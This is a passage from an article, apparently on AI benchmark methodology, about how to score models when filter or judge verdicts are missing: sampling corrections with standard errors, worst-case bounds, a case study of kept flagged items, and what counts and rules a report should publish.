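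If retries fail, the builder can try a second filter of a different kind. *AdversaBench* (2026) uses three judges to confirm that a model has given a bad response. If they disagree, or one of them returns an unusable reply, a fourth model decides. The published data distinguish these cases from unanimous ones, so users can leave them out. The fourth model may well share the other judges' mistakes on these cases, so a builder should check its accuracy on them specifically.

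Even a mediocre second filter can make the score much more accurate. In the 1,000-item example, suppose the filter correctly classifies 80% of the undecided items, and its mistakes are unrelated to how the model scores. It admits 80 of the 100 sound items and 20 of the 100 flawed ones. The model then gets 602 out of 800, or 75.25%, which is 1 point too low. Dropping all the undecided items made the score 3.75 points too high, and admitting them all made it 7.4 points too low.

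Human review takes more work, but it can find faults that no filter was designed to detect. The AI Security Institute recommends reading records of agents' work partly because bugs in a test can make a model look less capable than it is. But many of its 6,390 records were as long as a novel, so a builder would normally need software to choose which ones people should read. If reviewers find what is wrong with an item, repairing it is usually better than dropping it.

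Some items will stay undecided, and the builder can publish them as a separate category. Zhai and colleagues did this with their 689 uncertain questions, labelling each with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Specialists can then find the questions they are able to settle. But someone still has to decide whether the category counts towards the main score.

The builder can also publish the score under both rules. For Gemini-3-Flash, Weng and colleagues report that rewording the policy changed 7.6% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when the judge read the same prompt again. That figure leaves out comparisons with an unreadable verdict. Counting each of them as a change gives 26.6%. On the study's summary score, where 1 is best, Gemini-3-Flash gets 0.41 if those comparisons are left out and 0.03 if they count as changes, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gets 0.28,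 so the choice of rule determines which of the two judges comes last.

The range should be wider. The 26.6% figure covers only 245 of the 300 items, because the study had already set aside the 55 whose repeated readings were unusable. Counting those 55 as changes too would raise the figure to about 40%. A builder who publishes worst-case bounds needs to compute them from the full list of items.

Finally, the builder can set a limit on undecided items and stop the run if their number exceeds it, much as Inspect does with errors. The builder can use the bias formula to choose the limit. If the builder will accept an error of 1 point and thinks models might score up to 30 points lower on the dropped items, the filter should drop no more than 1/30, or 3.3%, of the sound items. In the 1,000-item example, it drops 12.5%. A less drastic option is to publish the result without drawing conclusions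 from it. *JudgeSense* does this when a judge agrees with itself on less than 90% of identical prompts.

### Correcting the score by sampling

A builder who cannot afford to review every undecided item can review a random sample and use it to correct the score. In the 1,000-item example, experts review 50 of the 200 undecided items and find that 25 are sound. The first model gets 13 of those 25 right. Each reviewed item stands for four undecided ones, because 200 divided by 50 is 4, so the estimated score is

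(560 + 4 × 13) / (700 + 4 × 25) = 612 / 800 = 76.5%

The true figure in the example is 76.25%. Without the correction, the builder would have published 80%.

Another sample of 50 would give a slightly different answer. To estimate how different, the builder assigns each reviewed item a value: 0 if it is flawed, 1 − T if it is sound and the model got it right, and −T if it is sound and the model got it wrong. Here T is the estimated score, 0.765. The standard error is then approximately

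(U / D) × √[(1 − n/U) × s² / n]

where U is the number of undecided items (200), n is the number reviewed (50), D is the estimated number of sound items (800), and s is the standard deviation of the assigned values (0.378). The result is 1.16 points, for a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points and an interval of 74.2% to 78.8%. The worst-case bounds for the same model ran from 66.7% to 81.6%, so reviewing 50 items narrows the range from 15 points to less than 5.

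This margin applies to the score on the candidate pool. If the pool is a sample from a larger body of possible questions, the total margin is about 3.7 points.

The sample has to be random. If the experts choose the 50 items that look easiest to settle, those items will probably also be easier for the models, and multiplying by four will multiply the error. The experts may also fail to decide on some of the sampled items. Suppose they find 25 sound and 20 flawed but cannot settle the other 5, and the model got 2 of those 5 right. If the report leaves the five unsettled, the estimate could range only from 75.4% to 76.7%, before allowing for sampling error.

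Ranking two close models takes more work than correcting one score. Suppose the second model, which got 546 of the accepted items right, gets 18 of the 25 sound items right. Its estimated score is 77.25%, or 0.75 points above the first model's. If 8 of the 25 were answered correctly only by the second model and 3 only by the first, the margin of error on that difference is about 2.8 points. The sample reverses the order that dropping the undecided items would have given, but the margin is too wide to establish which model is better.

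A benchmark builder can review a larger share of the refusals than of the timeouts, provided that each group is then weighted by its actual size. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* when they checked a language model's assessments of 700 explanations written by judges. A person reviewed all 78 explanations that the model had rejected, but only 42 of the 622 it had accepted. The person agreed with 68 of the rejections and all 42 acceptances, an agreement rate of 91.7%. Because rejections were heavily overrepresented in this sample, the researchers weighted the two groups by their actual sizes, which raised the rate to 98.6%. Both rates may be too high because the reviewer could see the model's verdicts.

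### A benchmark that kept its flagged items

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* mainly tests judges, but its benchmark also provides a rare check of what would have happened under the opposite rule. Each of its 2,092 basic items pairs a correct answer with one containing an error that GPT-4o planted. GPT-4o also rated the error's subtlety from 1 to 5, and the software tried up to three more times if the rating was below 4. For 431 items (20.6%), no attempt reached 4.

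One of the researchers reviewed all 431 items, confirmed that each contained the intended error, and kept them. The team then recalculated seven judges' results without these items, and no result changed by more than 2.4 points.

The flagged items were far from random. Of the 431, 254 were among the 523 items in which the planted error was a missing qualification, such as an exception to a legal rule. Dropping the flagged items would have removed 49% of that category and 11% of the rest. Yet the judges' scores on the category changed by at most 1.7 points. By the bias formula, their scores on its flagged and unflagged items therefore differed by at most about 3.5 points.

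This is good evidence that the decision made little difference here, but limited support for admitting undecided items elsewhere. The filter had already classified the errors in these items as too easy to spot, and a person had then checked every item. Most judges also scored above 90% on most measures, which left little room for change. The method is more widely useful than the result because it requires no new model runs, and a builder who finds that the scores barely change doesn't need to settle which rule is right.

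### What to publish, and when to fix the rule

Readers can only repeat such a calculation if they know how many items each score covers. Papers disagree about how many challenges are in Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges. It has 40 according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), 39 "in the full set" according to *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), and 42 according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The last paper cites a score of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 37 challenges, or about 20 solved. Anthropic had left out the others "due to infrastructure constraints". If the model had solved all the missing challenges, its score would have been 56%, 57.5% or 60%, depending on whether the full set has 39, 40 or 42 challenges.

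A benchmark report can prevent this confusion with a short table. For the 1,000-item example, it might look like this, with invented reasons for the undecided items:

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 |
| Filter's verdicts | 700 accepted, 100 rejected, 200 undecided |
| Reasons for undecided items | 130 timeouts, 45 ties, 25 refusals by the judge |
| Review of undecided items | 50 chosen at random: 25 sound, 25 flawed |
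| Model's grades on accepted items | 560 right, 140 wrong, 0 missing |
| Score if undecided items are dropped | 560 of 700 (80.0%) |
| Score if undecided items are admitted | 620 of 900 (68.9%) |
| Score corrected by sampling | 76.5%, plus or minus 2.3 points |

The report should also state the retry rule and the version of every model used as a filter or grader. The "Judge Card" that Weng and colleagues propose has fields for both, and for the number of unreadable verdicts and the results under each way of counting them. If the report breaks the score down by subject, it should give separate counts for each subject. After discovering the refusals, Menezes and colleagues changed their software to print the number of refusals for every model and the number of graded items beside every category average.

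Even a builder who publishes all the counts should fix the rule before seeing any scores. With six kinds of missing verdict and two possible defaults for each, there are 64 possible rules. Almost any of them can be reasonably defended, so after seeing the scores a developer could pick the most flattering one in good faith.

The rule has to cover missing verdicts specifically. Before their study, Weng and colleagues committed to treating an effect as practically important only if rewording changed more than 5% of verdicts beyond the normal variation. When they later repeated the measurement for Gemini-3-Flash, the figure was 3.2% without the unreadable verdicts and 17.7% with each of them counted as a change. Whether the judge crossed the threshold depended on how unreadable verdicts were counted, which the threshold did not specify. If an unforeseen fault forces a builder to change the rule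 after testing has begun, they can publish the scores under both rules.
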